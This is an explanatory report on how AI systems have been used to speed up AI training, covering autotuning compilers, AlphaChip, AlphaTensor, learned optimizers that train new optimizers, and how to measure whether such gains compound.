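# AI systems that speed up their own training: kernels, compilers, schedules and training programs

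## Where training time goes, and how a local speedup becomes a smaller saving

AI developers now use AI systems to improve the software and hardware that train AI models. An efficiency gain is self-applied when the developer uses it to train the system that found it or that system's successors. The important questions about such gains are how much they reduce the time or cost of a whole training run, and whether one round of them makes the next round larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the best-documented case, in which a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The difference between the two figures depends mostly on where the time in a training run goes.

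### One training step

A large language model is a stack of layers, each containing matrices of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each step starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the layers from first to last, multiplying by each layer's matrices. They then compare the predictions with the real text and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips go from the last layer to the first and compute the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed. The optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then updates the weights before the next batch.

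The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, counts the operations for each token. The forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass does four operations per weight, because each weight matrix needs two matrix multiplications, one for its own gradient and one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer. Engineers therefore commonly estimate that training takes about 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) operations.

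A large run spreads this work over thousands of chips, which then have to exchange data. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes the main ways to do this. In the simplest, every chip holds a full copy of the weights and processes its share of the batch, and the chips add up their gradients so the copies stay identical. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, each chip stores a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices shortly before it needs them. In both cases, the chips can do most of the communication while they compute. Developers can also split a single matrix across several chips, but then the next multiplication can't start until the chips have swapped their partial results.

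Liu, Chengze and colleagues (2026), in *DMuon-2*, timed a training step on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for a model that controls robots from images and instructions. The step took 458.8 milliseconds. The backward pass took 285.5 milliseconds and the forward pass 139.7, very close to the predicted two-to-one ratio. Communication that did not overlap with computation took another 14.4 milliseconds, idle time 12.7, and the weight update only 6.5. Sixteen GPUs is a small cluster, and communication's share of the time tends to grow with cluster size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts that share at 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs when each GPU stores a slice of the weights.

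### Arithmetic and data movement

Engineers sum up how well a run uses its hardware in one ratio, chip utilization (formally "model FLOPs utilization", a FLOP being one arithmetic operation):

utilization = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (peak operations per second of the chips)

Training runs fall well short of their hardware's peak throughput. Google's *tpu v4 benchmarking* lists utilization of 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 32% for DeepMind's Gopher and 46% for Google's PaLM, all models from 2020 to 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises aiming for more than 40%.

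Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a current run. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GPUs. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for any one token, so by the rule of six the run needed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster could have done that in 2.8 days at peak speed without interruptions, but the run took 21.9 days. Utilization was 21% when training ran steadily, and 18% with the slow warm-up after each restart averaged in. Also, only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that counted toward the final model; the rest went mainly to 103 recoveries from failures and to 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. This leaves a lot of room for an AI system or a human engineer to find savings, even though H100s reach only perhaps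 80 to 85% of their advertised peak speed.

Much of the loss comes from data movement. A chip has to load numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, shows how to tell whether loading or arithmetic limits the speed. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so an operation keeps the arithmetic units busy only if it does at least about 300 calculations for each byte it loads. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ calculations but moves only about 3n² numbers, so doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the data by four. Large matrix multiplications therefore easily exceed 300 calculations per byte, which is a large part of why developers build models out of them. Adding two lists of numbers, or rescaling one, does less than one calculation per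 byte however long the lists are, so the arithmetic units spend nearly all of that time waiting for data.

Memory speed can limit even matrix multiplication. The matrices don't fit into the small fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the program cuts them into blocks (tiling) and loads some of the data more than once. With square blocks of side b, the chapter's formula gives about b/2 calculations per byte. Google's TPU v5e chip needs 240 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Blocks of side 128 give only 64, so the units have to wait for data. Blocks of side 512 give 256, which is just enough, if they fit in the fast memory.

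Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled a layer of BERT, an early language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, found a similar share on quite different hardware. When they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight AMD GPUs, matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time spent on the forward and backward passes. (Their setup left out compiler fusion, described below, which would have reduced some of the remaining time.) They also found that the largest single cause of lost speed was the GPUs' power management, which lowers the clock frequency, a problem that rewriting the arithmetic does not directly address.

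### The layers that someone can optimize

The lowest layer is the chip. *How to Think About TPUs*, in How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU as a matrix multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. A designer can change either part. For example, circuits for 8-bit numbers let a TPU v5e do about twice as many operations per second as it does on 16-bit numbers.

Kernels are the layer above the chip, small programs that each run one operation on it. Reflection's engineers found that a kernel for normalization, which rescales the numbers passed between layers of the model, took up so many of the GPU's processing units that the kernels handling communication had to wait. They replaced it with a faster version that left some units free, and the time per training step fell by 10%.

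A compiler translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. One of its most useful optimizations is fusion, which merges several operations into a single kernel. If one operation adds two lists and the next rescales the result, the fused kernel does both without writing the intermediate list to memory and reading it back. Reflection used the compiler in PyTorch, a common programming framework, to fuse several such steps in Beam.

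Job placement determines which machines work together. Reflection kept the groups of GPUs that exchange the most data inside one rack, where the links are much faster than those between racks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

A better optimizer or learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the weight changes should be at each stage of training) lets the model learn more from each step. Unlike the changes described so far, it does not affect the hardware's speed. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, reaches a given loss with less computation than AdamW, the usual choice.

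Model design is the top layer. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the network contains many alternative blocks and sends each token to a few of them, so Beam uses under 5% of its weights per token. Routing the tokens requires extra communication, so such a model can have poor chip utilization and still be cheap to train. Design also depends on the layers underneath. Reflection had been using attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) of size 256, but found that the best available kernel had a bug at that size on its new chips. It settled on 128, which more kernels supported and which showed no loss of quality.

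### The saving formula

Suppose a run takes time T, and one component of it, say a kernel, accounts for a fraction f. The component takes fT and everything else takes (1 − f)T. Call the component's old running time divided by its new one the local speedup, s. After the improvement the component takes fT/s, and the whole run takes

(1 − f)T + fT/s

Subtract this from T, divide by T, and what remains is the end-to-end saving, the fraction by which the run gets shorter:

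end-to-end saving = f(1 − 1/s)

Computer scientists know this relation as Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical run where one kernel takes 10% of the time, making that kernel twice as fast saves 0.10 × (1 − 1/2), or 5%, of the total time. Making it ten times as fast saves 9%. Making it infinitely fast would save 10%, because the other 90% of the run hasn't changed.

| Component's share of the run | Saving at s = 1.25 | Saving at s = 2 | Saving at s = 10 | Upper limit |
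|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (the weight update timed by Liu and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% (the invented kernel) | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 60% (roughly, all matrix multiplication) | 12% | 30% | 54% | 60% |

A 25% speedup of all matrix multiplication would save more time than a tenfold speedup of the invented kernel. But chip vendors have tuned matrix multiplication hardest, so a large f tends to come with a small s. Speeding up a kernel also reduces the saving from speeding it up again. Once the invented kernel has doubled in speed, it makes up 5.3% of the shorter run, and doubling its speed again saves 2.6% of that run.

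The formula assumes that the parts of a run happen one after another, which is only roughly true. Suppose a step has 100 milliseconds of computation and 90 of communication, perfectly overlapped, so it takes 100 milliseconds. Halving the computation shortens the step only to 90 milliseconds, because the communication still takes that long, so the saving is 10% instead of the 50% the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate a saving. Part of Reflection's gain from its normalization kernel came from communication that the old kernel had been delaying, and a profile of that kernel's own running time would not have included that delay.

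A claim about "training time" may refer to only one stage of a much longer process. Beam's main training used 6,144 GPUs for about three weeks. The reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and getting scored on the results, used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, more than twice the GPU-time. For every GPU updating weights in this second stage, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were running the model to produce the attempts, so a faster backward pass would have helped only 16 to 20% of the GPUs in this stage.

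Some of the biggest savings come from reducing unproductive time rather than speeding up arithmetic. For the last fifth of the main training, Reflection relaunched the job with fixes to its alerts, its hardware checks and how often it saved progress. The productive share of elapsed time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which means the same number of steps takes about a fifth less time. Doubling the speed of components that make up 40% of the run would save about as much.

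### Four quantities that reports mix up

Suppose an AI agent spends two days rewriting the hypothetical kernel, and a human team would have needed two months to get the same result. A press release about this work could lead with the local speedup of 2, the end-to-end saving of 5%, or the engineers' time saved, which is most of two months. The compute-efficiency gain, meaning the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of model performance, is zero, because the model needs exactly as many operations as before and the chips just finish them sooner.

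Percentages add to the confusion because "25% faster" can mean two things. It may mean that the speedup s is 1.25, which cuts the running time by 20%, or that the running time falls by 25%, which makes s about 1.33. When a source gives both running times, it's safer to calculate s from them.

Saving engineers' time is a real benefit, but a different one from a shorter training run. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve cut kernel tuning from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That affects how soon the next improvement arrives and how many kernels are worth tuning, but it isn't part of the training time saved, f(1 − 1/s).

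A method that improves compute efficiency can also make each step slower. Muon has to process whole matrices at once, which is awkward when they are split across many chips. In measurements by Liu and colleagues, steps with one reasonably careful implementation took a median of 4.6% longer than with AdamW. A naive implementation took about twice as long per step as their finished system, which roughly matches AdamW's step time. If Muon needed 20% fewer steps (an invented figure), the careful version would shorten the run by 16%, and the naive one would make it much longer. A correct comparison therefore needs both the number of steps and the time per step.

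### Three degrees of self-application

Claims that AI "improves its own training" differ in how literally "its own" should be taken. In the loosest sense, an AI tool improves training in general. For example, a small neural network might predict how long candidate kernels will run, which helps a compiler pick good settings for every model it compiles. The developers of those models benefit, but the small network doesn't design anything, and a faster compiler barely improves its predictions.

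A stronger claim is that a model's gains are self-applied, meaning that it improves the training of its own successors, as Gemini did through AlphaEvolve. The developer can then train the successor for less money or spend the saving on training it for longer. This doesn't show that the successor is any better at finding improvements.

The strongest claim is that the improved successor then makes the next improvement, which closes the loop. A closed loop may or may not compound, meaning that each gain makes later gains larger or faster. Ordinary multiplication of savings is easily mistaken for compounding. Two separate savings of 5% leave a run at 0.95 × 0.95 of its original length, a total saving of 9.75%, regardless of who found them or in what order.

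Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field. They say that repeated optimization is not by itself recursive improvement, and that published studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Showing that gains compound would take something like a controlled comparison, with the old model and its successor given the same code to speed up, the same tests and the same computing budget. If the successor found more speedups, researchers would still need to work out how much of its advantage came from the earlier self-applied gains, and how much from new data, more chips and human research that would have arrived anyway.

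## 2017 to 2022: Machine learning tunes compilers, chip layouts and matrix multiplication

The first AI systems to speed up neural networks each worked on one layer of the stack, such as kernel settings or chip layout, and most were far smaller than those networks. The most common type was the autotuner, a program that chooses another program's settings by automatic search.

### Autotuning step by step

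An engineer can write the same matrix multiplication in a huge number of ways by changing the size of the blocks, the order of the loops or how the threads divide the work. All the versions compute the same result, apart from rounding, but some run many times faster than others. The fastest version depends on the chip and the size of the matrices, so the open-source compiler that *TVM* (2018) describes builds a specialized version of each operation for each layer of a network.

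A single GPU operation can have billions of versions, far too many to try. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, presented AutoTVM, a tuner that tries only the promising ones. It works like this:

1. An engineer defines the search space by writing a template, with blanks for the block sizes, the loop order and other settings.
2. A cost model predicts how fast each candidate will run, based on the running times measured so far. AutoTVM uses these predictions to guide 128 parallel searches by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck.
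3. AutoTVM compiles a batch of 64 candidates and times them on the chip. Most are ones that the cost model rates highly, but about 5% are random, in case the cost model is wrong about part of the space.
4. AutoTVM retrains the cost model on all the measurements and goes back to the second step.

Compiling and timing a candidate takes only a few seconds, so a cost model is useful only if it is faster than that. Chen and colleagues tested two cost models. One adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, using inputs such as how much memory each loop in the code touches and how often it reuses the data.

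The cost model only has to put the candidates in the right order, so its training penalizes pairs that it ranks wrongly. If candidates i and j have measured times cᵢ and cⱼ and predicted costs fᵢ and fⱼ, the penalty is

log(1 + exp(−sign(cᵢ − cⱼ) × (fᵢ − fⱼ)))

The penalty is 0.05 when the slower candidate's predicted cost is higher by 3, and 3.05 when it is lower by 3.

With these cost models, AutoTVM found versions of operations that ran twice as fast as those from random search. Whole networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times faster than in existing frameworks such as TensorFlow, which relied on hand-written kernel libraries. The tests used an Nvidia Titan X GPU and two ARM chips of the kind used in phones and small devices. They covered only inference (running a trained network), which has no backward pass or weight updates.

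AutoTVM's templates took a lot of work to write, and TVM's code soon contained more than 15,000 lines of them. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with general rules that generate a program's loop structure automatically. Ansor fills in the details at random, then improves the complete programs by evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines the best ones. It also decides how to divide search time among the parts of a network, such as the 29 distinct pieces of ResNet-50, an image recognition network. It repeatedly estimates how much tuning each piece further would speed up the whole network, which applies the saving formula f(1 − 1/s) to the search itself.

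Ansor ran networks up to 3.8 times faster than the best alternative on an Intel processor, 2.6 times faster on an ARM processor and 1.7 times faster on an Nvidia V100 GPU. These figures are maxima, and Zheng and colleagues tested only inference, on at most 16 inputs at a time, so the results are little evidence of how much Ansor would speed up training. Ansor's advantage over the chip vendors' libraries was larger for unusual shapes and small batches, which engineers find hard to optimize by hand. Most of the time spent training large language models goes to big, regular matrix multiplications, where that advantage is likely to be smaller.

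### Google's compiler for TPUs

Google had a stronger reason to tune training, since it trains its own models on its own chips. Its compiler, XLA, normally picks block sizes with a hand-written formula that estimates how long a kernel will take to transfer data and how long it will take to compute, then uses the larger of the two. Engineers have to revise the formula for every new generation of chips.

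In *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues trained a neural network to use in place of the formula. The network takes a kernel as input in the form of a graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges show where the data goes. The researchers compiled 104 programs with many different settings to get 25 million training examples for block sizes and 208 million for fusion.

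The researchers first tested the network on randomly selected programs that it had not seen. These programs ran 3.7% slower on average with the network's block sizes than with the best possible ones, compared with 6.1% slower with the formula's. But on programs that the researchers had picked for being unlike the training data, the network did worse than the formula, with a slowdown of 6.3% compared with 2.3%. When the researchers put the network into the compiler, most of the test programs ran about as fast as before and some ran a few percent slower, though one translation model outside the test set sped up by 20%.

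The network's clearest benefit was reducing the TPU time needed for the search. Google's autotuner normally spent ten minutes testing options on a TPU to decide which operations to fuse. With the network, it could search for an hour on an ordinary processor, test the best options on a TPU for one minute, and find equally fast programs.

Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers*, described a more complete autotuner, XTAT. It tunes fusion, block sizes, the layout of matrices in memory and several compiler flags, and it can use a learned cost model to narrow the options. On 150 programs from Google's products and research, the average speedup was 5% and the maximum was 2.4 times, but only 43 programs gained 5% or more.

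The 150 programs included both training and inference, but Phothilimthana and colleagues do not say how many there were of each. The two largest speedups, 2.4 times and 1.5 times, were both for inference. The training programs they name sped up less: 14% for a recommendation model, 13% and 11% for two object detection models, and 7% for a few versions of ResNet. These speedups apply to the whole program rather than one kernel, so a 14% speedup cuts the running time by about 12%.

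Phothilimthana and colleagues also compared several search methods for choosing which operations to fuse. Simulated annealing and evolutionary search found better settings more reliably than reinforcement learning.

By 2021 Google was using XTAT every day to tune block sizes and flags for its most heavily used programs. *CATWILD* (2026), by Cano, Wang and colleagues, describes the system that grew out of it. CATWILD tunes jobs that account for about 70% of Google's TPU training time, and speeds up whole programs by an average of 5 to 15%, depending on the type of chip. These speedups are estimates, because CATWILD tests each program on a single chip and predicts how long communication between chips would take. Google would save 3 to 9% of its TPU training time if all these jobs ran with their tuned settings. The paper does not report the actual saving, which must be lower because many jobs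 don't pick up the settings. Cano and colleagues estimate that the tuning saves 8 to 30 times what it costs.

Jobs that account for another 20% of the training time have opted out, mainly because their owners worry about numerical errors. A different block size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Most models tolerate this, but Cano and colleagues describe a case in which one such change reduced accuracy by 2% and four together reduced it by 20%. CATWILD checks the output of each tuned kernel against the default version, but this can miss errors that build up across a whole model.

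### Dividing a network among chips

Autotuners change how a chip runs its part of a network. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) studied which chip should run which part. Engineers usually decided this by rules of thumb, such as putting each layer on its own GPU.

The researchers trained a policy network, which reads a list of a model's operations and assigns each one to a device. A translation model had 22,097 operations, too many for the policy network to handle, so they first merged them into 280 groups. Machines then ran the model for ten steps with each proposed placement and measured the average time per step, leaving out the first. For K placements, the policy network's weights changed according to the gradient

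(1/K) × Σ (Rₖ − B) × ∇ log p(placement k)

Here R is the square root of the measured time, B is a moving average of recent values of R, and p is the probability the policy network assigned to the placement. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so placements that run faster than average become more likely.

Unlike most work from this period, the paper reports the time for complete training runs. Training the translation model on four GPUs took 165.7 hours with the learned placement and 229.6 hours with the experts' placement, a saving of 27.8%. Inception-V3, an image recognition network, trained 19.7% faster than with the standard method. In two other tests, which measured time per step, the policy network put everything on one GPU, which was no faster than the simplest human choice.

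The search took 12 to 27 hours and used up to 160 workers, each of which ran the model to time a placement. If each worker needed its own machine, a full-sized search would have used at least 1,920 machine-hours to save 64 hours on one machine. Someone would have to train the translation model about 30 times to save as much machine time as the search used.

### AlphaChip

In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Goldie and Mirhoseini pointed out that laying out a chip is similar to dividing a neural network among devices. Both problems involve assigning a graph of connected parts to a limited set of places. The same researchers led the project that Google later named AlphaChip, which they and their colleagues first described in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

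AlphaChip lays out one block of a chip at a time. An agent places the block's large components, mostly memories, one after another on a grid. A conventional algorithm then positions the small logic cells around them. The agent's reward depends on estimates of total wire length and how crowded the wires are, because a full evaluation with commercial design software can take hours. The agent trains on many blocks before it starts a new one, and Mirhoseini and colleagues found that with more of this training it produced better layouts faster. They reported that it needed less than six hours for a job that took engineers weeks.

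Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive TPU generations. According to the company, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human team's layouts, 15 blocks of the v5p with wires 4.5% shorter, and 25 blocks of Trillium with wires 6.2% shorter. Shorter wires can make a chip faster or reduce its power use, but Google gave no figure for the effect on training time.

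Several researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. Google had published the method in *Nature* in 2021, but had tested it on confidential TPU blocks. In *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022), a group that included the Google researcher Satrajit Chatterjee argued that the original comparisons had used weak versions of the alternatives, and that well-implemented simulated annealing did better. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code on open chip designs. They found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually beat Google's code, and that the code relied on starting positions from commercial software, which the *Nature* paper had not described. The chip design researcher Igor Markov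 drew on both studies to argue that the *Nature* paper's main claims did not hold up.

Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean of Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the agent on other blocks, had used a twentieth as many machines to generate its experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. They also noted that Markov's article contained no new experiments and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was using AlphaChip in its products.

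The lack of pretraining is a serious flaw in the test, since AlphaChip's main selling point is that it learns from earlier blocks. But Google had not released a pretrained agent at the time, and according to the documentation for its public code, an agent without pretraining matched the published results on an open test design. AlphaChip's use in real TPUs shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that reinforcement learning was better than a well-run conventional tool, because Google's production figures compare AlphaChip with human engineers, on designs that outsiders can't examine.

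Later work gives some support to the sceptics. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, say that reinforcement learning methods for chip layout often fall short of expert quality. They mainly blame rewards that focus on wire length, the measure Google used to report AlphaChip's progress.

### AlphaTensor

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, searched for new ways to multiply matrices. The usual method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so a programmer can apply it repeatedly. Applying it twice reduces the multiplications for a 4 × 4 grid of blocks from 64 to 49.

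AlphaTensor searched for such methods by playing a single-player game. A three-dimensional array of numbers, T, represents the multiplication problem, and any way of writing it as

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

gives a correct algorithm with R multiplications. Each u, v and w is a list of numbers, and ⊗ combines three lists into an array by multiplying every possible combination of their entries. On each move, the player chooses three lists and subtracts the resulting array from T. The game ends when only zeros remain, and each move costs a point, so the best score corresponds to the fewest multiplications. AlphaTensor learned to play with a neural network and a tree search, the same approach that DeepMind had used for chess and Go. An array of zeros proves that the algorithm is correct, so AlphaTensor couldn't get a good score with a wrong one.

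AlphaTensor's best-known result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for training neural networks. Other results apply to ordinary numbers, such as a method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a shorter running time, because the extra additions are limited by memory speed, so DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular chips. On an Nvidia V100 and a TPU v2, both from 2017, the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the standard method. If matrix multiplication takes 60% of a training run, making all of it 15% faster would save about 8%. That would be a large gain, but the tests used matrices with at least 8,192 rows and columns, and many multiplications in a real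 run are smaller. DeepMind did not report using the algorithms in production training. Such methods also tend to produce larger rounding errors, which is a drawback for training in low precision.

### How far the loops closed

Faster training would have helped most of these systems very little. Ansor's cost model learns from fewer than 30,000 measurements and trains so quickly that Ansor retrains it from scratch every time. Ansor spends most of its search time compiling and running candidate programs. Kaufman and colleagues trained their network on a single machine with an Nvidia GPU, so faster TPU programs did not speed up its training. Google also trained the agent on GPUs in its original AlphaChip experiments, although the agent was laying out TPUs.

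AlphaTensor was the best candidate for a system that could speed up its own training, because it trained on TPUs and neural network training consists largely of matrix multiplication. But DeepMind did not report using the new algorithms to train it. The TPU work mainly benefited the much larger models that Google later trained on these chips with this compiler. Google did not use those models to design the tuners until 2025, when AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing block sizes.

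Some systems improved with use. AutoTVM tuned new operations 2 to 10 times faster when it reused measurements from earlier ones, and AlphaChip improved as it trained on more chip blocks. These gains came from extra data rather than faster training. AlphaChip's wire savings grew over three TPU generations, which may partly be due to this additional training, but Google's engineers were also improving the method, and the chips were different.

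Google's engineers used the autotuner's discoveries to improve the default settings of XLA, the company's compiler. This made every program faster before tuning and left less for the autotuner to find. In CATWILD's results, average speedups are smaller on two types of chip than on the others, mainly because the compiler's own predictions already suit those two better.

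## 2020 to 2023: Learned optimizers that were used to train themselves

A learned optimizer is a neural network that trains other neural networks, so once it works, researchers can use it to train a new version of itself. The tuners of the late 2010s, by contrast, produced improvements that were of little use in their own training. Luke Metz and colleagues at Google tried training learned optimizers with learned optimizers in three papers between 2020 and 2022.

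### How a learned optimizer works

Plain gradient descent changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − α × g

where g is the gradient and α is the learning rate. Engineers usually raise α at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, and they find a good schedule by trial and error. Adam, the hand-designed optimizer on which AdamW is based, also keeps moving averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to scale the steps. It still needs a learning-rate schedule.

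A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network. In the version that Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) presented in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, the rule is

w ← w + exp(a) × b

The network computes a and b separately for every weight. Its inputs include the gradient, several moving averages, the weight's current value, the recent loss and the number of steps so far. The number b gives the direction of the change, and exp(a) acts as the learning rate. If the network lowers a by 2.3 late in training, the steps become about ten times smaller, even though no one scheduled the decrease.

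Researchers train this network with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains some other model for hundreds or thousands of steps while its own weights, θ, stay fixed. The outer loop then measures how well that training went and adjusts θ. A backward pass through the whole inner run would be expensive and unstable, so Metz and colleagues used a method called evolution strategies. They add a small random change ε to one copy of θ and subtract it from another, train the same model with both copies, and compare the resulting losses L:

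estimated gradient = ε × (L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)) ÷ 2σ²

Here σ is the typical size of the random changes. Each estimate requires two inner runs, and the estimates are noisy, so each outer step averages many of them. Training a learned optimizer therefore takes a great deal of compute.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) looked at what schedule such a network learns. Their optimizer, VeLO, receives the fraction of the run completed as an input, and the user has to specify only the total number of steps. On three small models, its step sizes rose quickly at the start and then shrank gradually, as in a hand-made schedule, although nobody had programmed this. The step sizes also differed by up to a factor of a million between weight matrices of the same model, far more than with any of the hand-designed optimizers they examined. VeLO makes much of its progress just before the specified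 end, so it works poorly when users extend a run.

### 2020: A trained optimizer trains new ones

For the 2020 paper, the researchers trained their optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, including image classification and language modeling, using 1,024 multi-core processors in parallel. On average it did better than Adam, whether Adam used one learning rate for all tasks or the best of 14 for each task. It did slightly worse than tuned Adam on a larger image recognition network, and it needed more than five times as much memory per weight.

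They then used the finished optimizer in place of Adam in the outer loop to train new optimizers from random starting weights. For comparison, they trained others with Adam at two learning rates, the one they had used for the original optimizer and the one that worked best over 10,000 outer steps. To measure progress, they used the new optimizers to train 100 models, with five random starts each.

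Metz and colleagues found that the learned optimizer trained new optimizers about as well as Adam did for the first 10,000 outer steps, which was surprising because none of its 6,000 training tasks involved training an optimizer. After that, the new optimizers got worse, probably because the learned optimizer had never been trained on longer runs. The learned optimizer also made no progress without a hand-written rule that limited every gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1.

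Metz and colleagues used learned optimizers to train new ones for one round, which was no faster than training them with Adam. They did not report using the new optimizers to train a third generation, and there was little reason to expect a speedup if they had.

### 2021: A population that starts from nothing

The 2020 optimizer had still learned from Adam. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed hand-designed optimizers from the process. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and used them to train one another:

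1. Each optimizer's weights receive updates from an outer optimizer, picked at random from the same ten.
2. About every three hours, the system takes two optimizers at random and tests both on 100 tasks. It keeps the weights of the better one, along with the outer optimizer that was training it.
3. With a probability of 50%, it then switches to a different outer optimizer from the population. With a probability of 10%, it also changes how many inner steps each gradient estimate covers.

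The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged (the loss grew out of control). After several days they were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster and eventually beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, at least on the tasks they had trained on.

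Metz and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop, in which better optimizers improve themselves faster. Such a loop is compounding in the strict sense, and the explanation is plausible because the optimizers in the outer loop were getting better. But the experiment had no control, and a network trained by an ordinary fixed optimizer can also improve slowly at first and then quickly. A more convincing test would have compared how well an optimizer from the second day and one from the eighth each trained the same new optimizer from scratch.

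The results also depended on selection among the optimizers, using tasks and a rule for choosing winners that researchers wrote. The system applied this rule throughout. Selection was probably most important early on, when the randomly initialized optimizers could hardly improve anything through their own updates. Metz and colleagues say that using a population stabilized training and made it speed up faster, but they do not report a run without selection. They also do not say whether progress was still accelerating after ten days, which would depend on how quickly further improvements became harder to find.

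### VeLO: About 4,000 TPU-months

VeLO was an attempt to make learned optimizers useful by scaling them up. The researchers used about a hundred times as much computation as in 2020, roughly 4,000 TPU-months (one chip running for one month). To keep the optimizer fast, they gave it two levels. A larger network runs once for each weight matrix and produces the settings for a tiny network, which has only four units per hidden layer and runs for every weight.

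Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. They compared it with Adam, for which they tried about 15 learning rates per task. VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam on every task, less than a quarter as many on about half of them, and less than a sixteenth as many on 14%. These figures exclude the extra time VeLO takes per step.

VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and in runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse at each step than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though it processed four times as much text per step. So VeLO could not have cut the cost of the most expensive training runs.

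Metz and colleagues also repeated the self-training test, this time at full scale, using VeLO to train a new copy of VeLO on about 4,000 machines. The new optimizer improved at first but diverged after about 500 outer steps. VeLO did train an optimizer with the older 2020 design, which kept improving for three days. In smaller tests it often matched or beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, but not a more thoroughly tuned optimizer. Metz and colleagues conclude that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach". A hundredfold increase in computation did not make the loop stable, even though VeLO's training had included some tasks that involved training learned optimizers.

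Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, asked whether VeLO was worth the compute used to train it. They tested it against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings, on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. For each task, they set a target based on the best optimizer's typical result after three quarters of the time limit, and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. The table shows how many hours Adam and VeLO took.

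| Task | Training target, Adam | Training target, VeLO | Validation target, Adam | Validation target, VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks | 1.0 | not reached | 2.1 | not reached |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 1.6 | not reached | not reached | 1.6 |
| Classifying images | 13.4 | not reached | not reached | 17.4 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 2.6 | 3.7 | not reached | 2.4 |

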